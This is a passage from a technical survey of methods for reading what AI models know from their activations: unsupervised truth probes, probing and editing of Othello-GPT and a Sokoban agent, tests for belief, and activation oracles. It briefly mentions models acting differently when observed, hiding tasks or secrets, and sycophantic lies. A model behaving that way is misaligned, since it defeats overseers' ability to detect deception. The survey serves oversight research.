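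In the experiment, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews correctly only 50% of the time. PCA predicted the added word well, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights. Logistic regression trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations contained the right answers.

The researchers also tried a more realistic distraction by adding a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive" to each review. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. This doesn't prove that the methods found a representation of her beliefs, since a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the final label.

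In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of several texts correctly, except for texts about companies, where she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt never stated her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies, while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA mostly still gave the right answers.

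### Whose beliefs are consistent?

Burns has suggested that only a few features may have the logical structure of truth, so researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a language model predict text from the internet, and many of these sets of beliefs might be consistent enough to have this structure too.

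Stricter rules, such as requiring that a probe never give "A and B" a higher probability than "A", could exclude features like the added word. But a believer in astrology or a human observer fooled by a camera can also follow this rule. A consistency test can rule out directions that give contradictory probabilities, and passing it is evidence that a direction behaves like somebody's beliefs. The test can't show whose beliefs they are or whether they are true.

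### What the confidence term does

Later work explains why CCS often succeeds despite this. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama 2 7B with the full loss and with each of its two terms alone. On a dataset of statements about cities, the full loss gave 99% accuracy, the confidence term 98% and the consistency term 70%. The confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in well-made contrast pairs truth is often one of these directions.

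The two scores in a pair should cancel, but a small sum alone is a poor guide because it is easy to get along a direction where the activations barely vary. Suppose the two texts in a pair score 0.01 and 0.01 along one direction, and 3 and −2.8 along another. The sums are 0.02 and 0.2, so the first direction looks more consistent, but the second sum is much smaller relative to the size of its scores. Schouten and Bloem therefore minimise the sum relative to the variation in the activations. Their method has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights. It is about as accurate as CCS and more reliable at finding a feature that reverses within each pair, but that feature may not be truth.

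### Fine-tuning a model on its own labels

Other unsupervised methods, such as natural language autoencoders, don't use a probe. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tune the subject model itself on labels that it generates. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. It gives each set of labels a score:

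*U* = *α* × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

One of their examples has four claims. Two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the other two make a similar pair about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when the claims in favour of honesty and correct code are labelled true and the others false. If *α* is 50, the score is 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. The opposite labels are just as consistent, but if the model gives each a probability of 0.6, the score is about −102. Unlike CCS, ICM can tell which group is true because the model has already learned what the word "True" means.

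If all four claims were labelled true, the labels might be even easier to predict. With a probability of 0.95 for each label, the first part of the score is about −10. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so the penalty is 4 and the total is −14, which is higher than the score for the correct labels. All these probabilities are invented. ICM avoids such solutions by also repairing contradictions directly. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it.

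Wen and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on ICM's labels, judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% when trained on correct labels. The test most relevant to latent knowledge was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. People chose correctly about 60% of the time, while a model using ICM's labels did so 80% of the time, as often as one using correct labels. The researchers also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, but it did worse on mathematics and code.

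ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, ICM did no better than guessing.

Much of ICM's benefit may come from showing the model what the task is. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues repeatedly used a model's answers as examples in its next prompt, correcting contradictions each time. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels closed 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one trained on correct labels. Even starting from examples with random labels closed 62–96% of the gap. When the team ran ICM on a dataset of chatbot answers, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

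They also found that correct answers had leaked into one of the original tests, TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The consistency check used the true labels to decide which answers must agree. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all listed as wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The check forced all four to have the same label, so a model that labelled one correctly would label the other three correctly too.

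Other methods reward agreement among a model's own answers. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) samples several solutions to a problem and picks one that reaches the most common answer. It gives this solution only to a frozen copy of the model, which then guides the original's training. Common answers are more likely to be right, but if a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, this procedure would reinforce the mistake.

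*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. Labels are coherent if the pretrained model can describe them briefly. Seeking coherence therefore favours patterns to which the model already assigns high probability, which helps prevent overfitting. But a model trained on human text may also assign high probability to widespread human errors, so Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to think their simple methods would elicit superhuman knowledge from a very powerful model.

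### When truth is not the most prominent feature

Most of these tests used data in which truth was prominent, the labels were balanced and every question had an answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) removed these advantages one at a time. It tested CCS, PCA, repeated prompting and probes trained on labels from an easier task, but not ICM or other methods that fine-tune the model.

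Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt for a mathematics problem said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Adding punctuation to a solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points. When the prompt asked whether a real political statement was factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements more by political leaning than by factual accuracy.

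The researchers tested the effect of imbalance using sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version. The effect of imbalance is hard to predict, though. On mathematics problems, CCS worked at least as well when trained only on wrong solutions as when trained on a balanced set, even though subtracting the averages should have removed the information about truth.

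The methods were also overconfident about questions with no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements. The value judgements should have received intermediate scores, but the methods were about as confident on them as on the mathematics. In a summary of the work, they add that repeated prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. This is a reason for caution about *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, in which Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei apply ICM to moral judgements because the right labels are so hard to establish.

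Combining the CCS loss with labels from an easier task helped in some cases, as did combining many different probes, but neither was reliable. The researchers could see when a method failed because they had correct labels. Someone using these methods to detect an AI breaking the law in ways people can't recognise would have no such labels, so a failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

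## Checking that the agent uses what a probe finds

A successful probe doesn't prove that an agent knows what the probe reads. The probe may have computed the answer itself from other information in the activations. Or the answer may be in the activations but have little effect on what the agent does. This may be why Qwen 2.5 7B failed to report medical hazards that Basu and colleagues could read from its activations. Researchers use control tasks to estimate how much of a probe's success comes from its own computation, and they change activations to test whether the agent uses the information.

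### How much of the work the probe does

An activation often preserves most of the input, so a powerful classifier with enough training data could learn to compute almost anything from it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with a *control task*, which has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task but assigns the answers at random.

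The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

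| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is slightly more accurate than the linear probe, but it memorises so well that its accuracy is little evidence of whether ELMo represents grammar. Judging layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to tell which word is present.

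*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is a poor imitation of the real one because each word always has the same label, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy. In real English, "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes read a network with random weights, so selectivity depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a standard check, and interprets a low value as a sign that we can't tell what the probe relied on.

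Vera's test with shuffled labels checks for a leak between the training and test sets. No probe can predict random labels for questions it has never seen, so a score above chance would have revealed one. A control task instead measures how much the probe can memorise, because most of the test words also appear in the training data.

### Questioning an agent that explores a room

In DeepMind's *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (2020), Das, Carnevale and colleagues applied a more flexible probe to an agent that moves around and handles objects. They placed the agent in a simulated L-shaped room with a random selection of coloured objects. The agent saw the room through a first-person camera and received a reward for each object it visited. Once it had visited them all, it could collect the rewards again.

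A separate network, the decoder, took the agent's internal state at the end of an episode, together with a question such as "What is the color of the chair near the table?", and chose a one-word answer. The decoder is similar to ARC's reporter. The researchers trained it on correct answers but stopped its gradients from reaching the agent, so it could use only what the agent had stored for other reasons. Otherwise, training would also have taught the agent to store whatever the questions were about.

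The study compared three agents. One learned only to explore. Another, CPC|A, also learned to distinguish what it would see next from images taken from other episodes. The third, SimCore, learned to generate the images it would see after its next few actions. The study also included two agents as reference points. One received blank images, which shows how well the answers can be guessed from the questions alone. The other was trained on the questions as well, with no block on the gradients.

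| Agent | All questions | Shape of an object | Colour of an object | Number of objects of one colour | Colour of an object near another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank images | 29% | 4% | 10% | 24% | 9% |
| Exploration only | 31% | 4% | 10% | 38% | 9% |
| CPC\|A | 32% | 6% | 8% | 39% | 10% |
| SimCore | 60% | 72% | 81% | 57% | 59% |
| Trained on the questions | 63% | 96% | 81% | 57% | 72% |

Every agent that could see learned to explore well and visited each object more than once, but the decoder could recover detailed facts only from SimCore and the agent trained on the questions. CPC|A also learned to predict, but it did no better than the agent that only explored, possibly because an agent can often reject an image of a different room by its general appearance. To generate the next image, an agent has to remember which objects are where.

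Das and colleagues also tried decoders of different sizes. Adding layers, up to 12, made the decoder more accurate with SimCore, but no decoder could extract the right answers about shape from the agent that only explored, so the decoder was not producing the answers by itself. On questions about combinations missing from its training, such as a blue table, its accuracy was well above chance but lower than on questions about familiar combinations.

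These scores measure what the decoder can extract, which the agent may not use. CPC|A also navigated well, so an agent doesn't need such detailed facts to explore. To find out whether SimCore uses them, researchers would have to alter its memory of an object and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Changing the board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers have done this with a small language model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the board or the rules.

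The move to which Othello-GPT gave the highest probability was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the analogy of a crow that overhears people playing Othello and begins to call out legal moves. Someone looks at its perch and finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. The seeds suggest that the crow is keeping track of the game. To check that it relies on them, we could swap a seed and listen to the crow's next call.

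Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of an Othello board as black, white or empty from a network's activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. This left some doubt about whether the network itself represented the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a probe with a hidden layer might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello from its own training and work out the board itself. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on a network with random weights, which is evidence against this explanation, but a random network might also preserve the moves in a form that is harder to read.

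Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler reason why the linear probes failed. They had been trained to detect the wrong categories. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then 1 means black on black's turns and white on white's turns. A linear probe for black gives this number the same weight on every turn, so if it is right on black's turns, it will be wrong on white's.

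With the new categories, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with at most 75.0% for black and white. A probe that could detect only whether a square is empty would score roughly the lower figure. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so identifying those and guessing the colour of the rest would give about 76% accuracy. Because a linear probe is so simple, its success with the new categories also makes it much less likely that the probe is computing the board state itself.

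Nanda and colleagues then edited the board. If *x* is an activation and *d* is the probe's direction for "mine", they replaced *x* with

*x*′ = *x* + *αd*,

where *α* sets the strength of the edit. They did this at every layer, to make the model treat one of the opponent's discs as belonging to the current player. If the model uses this representation, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

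They tested 1,000 positions. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the model's ten most likely moves and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Each illegal move therefore counts as two errors, because it displaces a legal one. The edit reduced the average number of errors, measured against the altered board, from 2.72 to 0.10, or about one illegal move in every 20 positions. Edits that removed a disc worked even better, with an average of 0.02 errors. Li and colleagues had already obtained similar results with a more complicated method, even on boards that no legal game could produce, so the model can't have been recalling positions it had seen.

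However, the model doesn't always need the whole board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the model updates its board, then uses it to predict legal moves. But from about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board still worked in end games, with 0.11 errors, which suggests that the model uses the board alongside some other method. Goldstein and Levinstein mention research suggesting that the model gets from board to moves through thousands of narrow rules. Successful edits show that the board representation influences the moves, but not that it is the only influence.

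### Plans in Sokoban and chess

Othello-GPT predicts moves but doesn't try to win. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that solves Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent had learned to plan, even though it has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure.

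They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square. Combined across the grid, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

The probes did far better than similar probes given the puzzle instead of the agent's activations. But in the main comparison, those other probes were given at most a 3 × 3 patch of the grid, which is rarely enough to work out a plan. Stronger evidence comes from editing the activations. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box, where the agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares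 on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
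|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The comparison with random vectors matters because almost any strong edit to the agent's internal states might divert it from its usual route. The random vectors sometimes did, though their success rates varied widely from one vector to another. But the trained vectors worked far more often, and the agent still solved the puzzle, so the edits changed its plan rather than just disrupting it.

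Extra time improved the agent's plans. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes predicted its later behaviour more and more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit from such pauses at about the time its representations of these plans formed.

The probes here detect something closer to an intention than to a belief about the board. An assessor may find that more useful, since it shows what the agent will do before it acts.

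The evidence from chess is more limited. Li and colleagues cite 2021 work in which language models trained on lists of chess moves appeared to keep track of the board, but the researchers judged the models only by the moves they predicted. Bush and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found signs of look-ahead inside a chess-playing network but did not examine whether the network could plan more generally.

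*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Othello research as evidence at three levels: the model behaves as if it tracks the board, a probe can decode the board, and editing the board changes the model's behaviour. For language-model agents that carry out tasks, the evidence is mostly about decoding. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes could detect that an agent had a hidden task, but a high AUROC doesn't show that the agent used the representation the probe read. Edits may also be harder to maintain in such agents, because the original fact can return to an agent's activations at the next step if it keeps notes or rereads a file.

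### Four conditions for a belief

A representation that an agent uses may still not be a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for belief, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. Testing this requires settled facts, for which truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or what most Westerners believe.

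*Coherence* means the representation follows the rules of logic and probability and doesn't depend on wording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The representation should also cover combinations of sentences, such as two claims joined by "and". We can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent representation shouldn't mark both as true.

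*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across topics. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition mainly for practical reasons. If a model encoded truth differently for each topic, it might still track truth, but we could not read its beliefs about new topics.

A model *uses* a representation if it relies on that representation to decide what to output, as an agent relies on its beliefs. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If the model uses its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", it should recommend something worse, such as a newspaper, when researchers push that representation towards false.

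Othello-GPT and the truth directions found in language models meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | The board in Othello-GPT | Truth directions in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Very strong: 99.6% of squares | Strong on statements similar to the training data |
| Coherence | Mostly untested, because the model has no sentences to negate or combine | Mixed: some probes fail when a statement contains "not", but training on negated statements helps |
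| Uniformity | Strong across squares and turns, but only within one game | Mixed: probes transfer between many subjects but not to sycophantic lies |
| Use | Strong, though the model may also use other methods late in the game | Partial: edits can change the model's answers about whether statements are true |

To test whether a model uses a candidate truth direction, Marks and Tegmark asked it whether statements were true and shifted its activations along that direction. If the answers consistently get worse after such edits, the model was probably using the direction, at least for that task. It might not use the same direction when it writes code or advises a patient.

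It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a representation of a game. If we edit a model's representation of an Othello board, the rules determine which moves should follow. What should follow from a belief also depends on the model's goals. Accurate beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform a user or to deceive them, but it will say different things in each case. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that there is not yet a comprehensive test of use across tasks, and they leave open whether language models have any representation that meets all four conditions.

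### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a representation could meet all four conditions and still not be a belief. They point to *acceptance*, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For instance, an engineer might design a bridge assuming that every lane will be full of lorries, without expecting this ever to happen.

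Acceptances also guide action, apply to many subjects and have to be reasonably consistent with each other. Philosophers distinguish them from beliefs because a belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to another, while an acceptance depends on what is at stake. For example, the engineer may drop the assumption about lorries when estimating income from tolls. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones isn't designed to detect this difference. Friedman and Duede argue that to tell the two apart, we have to observe behaviour in many contexts while varying the evidence and the stakes.

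Another concern is that researchers may find only the concepts they look for. In Othello, probing for "black" and "white" pieces gave very different results from probing for "mine" and "yours". A probe meant to detect truth might likewise detect what experts widely believe, as Farquhar and colleagues warned about unsupervised methods.

Friedman and Duede accept research on internal states but think behaviour should guide it. Their example from neuroscience is the study of fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers had studied the brains of these fish using signals that affected the whole body, which turned out to resemble communication between fish. They tried the localised signals that prey produce only after watching the fish hunt, and this led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

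This is a good argument against relying on readings from a single context, but researchers can also take readings in many contexts. Behavioural evidence can also mislead, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge, because a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

### The case for internal access

Goldstein and Levinstein note that we know people mainly through a lifetime of behaviour and can see little of what happens in their brains, whereas with a language model we have much less behaviour to go on but "perfect internal access". Herrmann and Levinstein add that some standard ways of measuring human beliefs don't work for language models. For example, an experimenter can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it.

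The claim that behaviour is scarce has weakened as models have begun to work as agents. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves describe coding agents that divide a goal into steps, run tests and change their approach when something fails. Beliefs about the code and a desire to satisfy the user would naturally explain this behaviour. An assessor can also study the choices such agents make, and the theorem that a competent agent's policy determines a model of its environment relies only on choices.

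We can record every activation without knowing which differences matter. Researchers can easily miss a representation even with all this data, as they did with the early linear probes on Othello-GPT.

Goldstein and Levinstein think language models do represent the world, and cite the Othello edits as part of the evidence. They are less sure that the models have beliefs, because small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model's beliefs might be stable while its answers vary. Internal readings could help to test the second possibility. If a model's answers changed with the prompt while a representation it demonstrably uses stayed the same, that would suggest the underlying belief was stable.

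The evidence may also fit more than one set of beliefs. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies Quine's and Davidson's arguments about translation to Chalmers's idea of "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes and wants. If incompatible sets of beliefs and desires explain an agent's behaviour and internal organisation equally well, the record will depend partly on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we need either stricter constraints on interpretation or a different account of what beliefs are.

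Othello-GPT provides a mild example. The researchers called the representation "mine", but the model predicts both players' moves and has no side of its own, so "belongs to whoever moves next" describes it equally well. The edits rule out some alternatives, such as a fixed code for black and white, but they can't distinguish between descriptions that predict the same results. This often doesn't matter in practice. The owner of the SmartVault needs to know whether the diamond is gone, and any interpretation that gets this right in every situation would do. The choice matters more when the descriptions make different predictions about situations nobody has tested.

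### An experiment to separate them

An experiment could distinguish belief from acceptance, because the two predict different results. Suppose an agent manages a company's files and can delete old copies if a backup is complete. Researchers find a representation that seems to represent the claim "the backup is complete". They vary the evidence by changing whether the backup log shows success or errors, and separately vary how much harm a mistake would do. The table shows idealised readings, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a representation of belief and for one of acceptance.

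| Backup log | Cost of a mistake | Reading if it is a belief | Reading if it is an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports success | Low | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reports success | High | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Reports errors | Low | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Reports errors | High | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The agent's actions alone could be misleading. Suppose deleting the old copies saves 10 units of money, and the agent believes the backup is 95% likely to be complete. If a mistake costs 100, deleting them has an expected value of 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the agent should go ahead. If a mistake costs 1,000, the expected value is 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40, so the agent should check the backup first. Its behaviour changes with the stakes, as it would if it had only accepted that the backup was complete, but its belief stays the same.

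A tester could still estimate the belief from behaviour by gradually raising the penalty for a mistake. An agent that is 95% sure should stop deleting files when the penalty exceeds 200, because 0.05 × 200 = 10. Like the bets on whether a door will open, this works only if the agent weighs the penalties competently and isn't changing its behaviour for the test. A probe that reads the representation avoids that assumption, but it has to work equally well at every penalty level. Researchers would therefore need to train it on examples in which high and low penalties are equally common among true and false claims.

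The last step is to edit the representation and see how far the effects spread. In the same session, the agent might also have to estimate the risk of data loss for an insurer. If the representation is a belief, changing it from "complete" to "incomplete" should affect both the deletion and the estimate, whereas if it is an acceptance adopted only for the deletion, the estimate should stay the same. Random edits of the same size would provide a comparison, as in Sokoban.

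Mallen and colleagues' quirky models offer a partial precedent. The middle layers, where probes usually tracked the truth even for Bob, behaved more like belief, and the later layers more like something the model adopts for a particular context. But the experiments changed a name rather than the evidence or the stakes, and reading the two sets of layers doesn't show how the model would act if researchers edited either set.

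## Putting activations into sentences

Each probe answers only one question, so an assessor who doesn't know what to look for can't choose the right probe. Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to put activations into words. Some of these decoders answer whatever question the assessor types, as ARC wanted its reporter to do. Others describe an activation without being given a question.

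The decoder that Das and colleagues built for their room-exploring agent accepted questions, but it gave one-word answers and was trained only on questions about such rooms. A decoder that is a language model can accept questions unlike those it was trained on and answer in full sentences.

### LatentQA

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a copy of Llama 3 8B, the decoder, to answer open questions about the original model's activations. Each training example began with an instruction followed by an ordinary message. In one, the instruction is to imagine being a pirate, the message is a question about the colour of the sky, and the reply is "It be blue, matey". The decoder receives activations from this conversation and the question "How will the assistant speak?", and learns to answer "Like a pirate". OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote the 16,732 examples.

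Pan and colleagues often gave the decoder only the activations for the later message, so that it could not always succeed by picking out the word "pirate" from the activations for the instruction. By the later message, the model's attention heads have carried some information forward from the instruction, so even the activations for a question about the sky contain some information about the pirate instruction.

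In one test, the subject model had a hidden instruction to pretend to be Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. When the user asked for a sentence with the word "antidote", it wrote about a codebreaker, which would fit Alan Turing equally well. The decoder received only the activations for the user's request, but when asked for the assistant's most famous discovery, it named information theory. When all the possible personas were scientists, the decoder's accuracy in identifying them was 18.7 percentage points higher than that of GPT-4, which was given the full conversation.

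The decoder also answered questions about people, countries and products, such as which sport LeBron James plays. Its accuracy averaged about 70% across six kinds of fact, compared with 38% for linear probes. Pan and colleagues warned that they might be training the decoder to invent things, because nobody knows for certain what an activation contains.

### Text inversion

The result for LeBron James has a simpler explanation. His name is in the input, so the activations preserve it. The decoder is also a language model, so it could recover the name and answer that he plays basketball from what it learned in training. Its answer would then not show what the subject model had worked out. Researchers call this *text inversion*.

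Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B the input text and the question, but no activations. On the same six kinds of fact, it averaged 64%, the same as a LatentQA decoder. With another model, Ministral 8B, text alone scored 68%, compared with 61% for activations.

They also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then passed its imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. This two-step method was right about countries' currencies 82% of the time, compared with 79% for the LatentQA decoder, but it did worse on athletes' sports (76% compared with 84%). The activations therefore contain enough of the input text that reconstructing it could explain most of the decoder's success. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used decoders that had learned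 facts the subject model had not, and the decoders often answered from their own knowledge.

The Shannon test is less open to this objection because the user's request doesn't mention Shannon. But the subject model had also read the hidden instruction, so the decoder may still have recovered the instruction's words. A stricter test would use information that isn't in the input and that the decoder couldn't have learned elsewhere.

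### Activation oracles

Li and colleagues devised such a test, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, adapted it for decoders with broader training. They fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food. They gave a fine-tuned model only the words "My name is" and a person's name, and asked the decoder about that person's attributes. The decoder had trained only on the original model, so it had never encountered these people.

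An *activation oracle* is a decoder that can answer a wide range of questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Training data | Example of what the oracle must do | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA conversations | Describe the assistant's tone | The hidden instruction |
| Seven classification datasets | Say whether a film review is positive | Existing labels |
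| Ordinary text and conversations | Write the tokens just before or after the activations | The text itself |

The text-prediction task needs no labels, so any collection of text can supply more examples. Adding the task improved most scores even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a row of question marks and the assessor's question. Each question mark is a placeholder for one activation. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change its own activation *h* at each placeholder by adding the subject model's activation *v*, scaled to the length of *h*:

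*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of the vector. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. If *v* is (0, 40), scaling it to length 5 gives (0, 5), and the result is (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives the direction of *v* but not its size, which can vary greatly between layers.

On the fictional people, oracles for three open models gave the right answer about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for decoders without this training. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles therefore recovered some knowledge that was only in the weights. But the fine-tuned models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked an open question directly, so an assessor would have learned far more by asking. A name alone may not bring all six attributes into the activations, and an oracle can read only what is there. Oracles are more useful when a model has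 learned not to state what it knows, as in tests with planted secrets.

### Measuring what oracles can do

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) introduces AObench, a set of eleven tests. In one, the oracle must predict what answer a model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. In another, it must predict whether the model is about to change its line of thought. A third checks for text inversion by giving the oracle activations for identical tokens that followed different earlier text. An oracle that recovers only those tokens can't tell the cases apart.

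Bauer and colleagues changed the training and raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores 0. Replacing the LatentQA conversations gave the largest single gain, raising the score to 0.310. For the new data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. The researchers also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, trained it on text written by the subject model, and doubled the strength of the injection.

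Some earlier results had underestimated the oracles. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, but its AUROC was 0.83. It answered "No" to almost everything, but the difference between its "Yes" and "No" scores still separated the cases fairly well. Qwen3-0.6B has the same problem when it answers YES to every logic problem, so researchers can have trouble telling what the decoder knows as well as what the subject model knows.

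The oracle's answers can also be poor when it reads only one activation. Asked why a model was about to reconsider, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Asking the subject model the same question, with the full text available, worked about as well as giving the oracle 20 activations.

Oracles trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never did significantly better. If an assessor already knows the question and has labelled examples, a probe is therefore likely to do just as well using far fewer resources. An oracle's main advantage is that it can answer questions for which nobody has trained a probe.

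### Natural language autoencoders

Apart from the text-prediction task, oracles learn from questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained without questions, on the principle that a good description of an activation should contain enough information to rebuild it.

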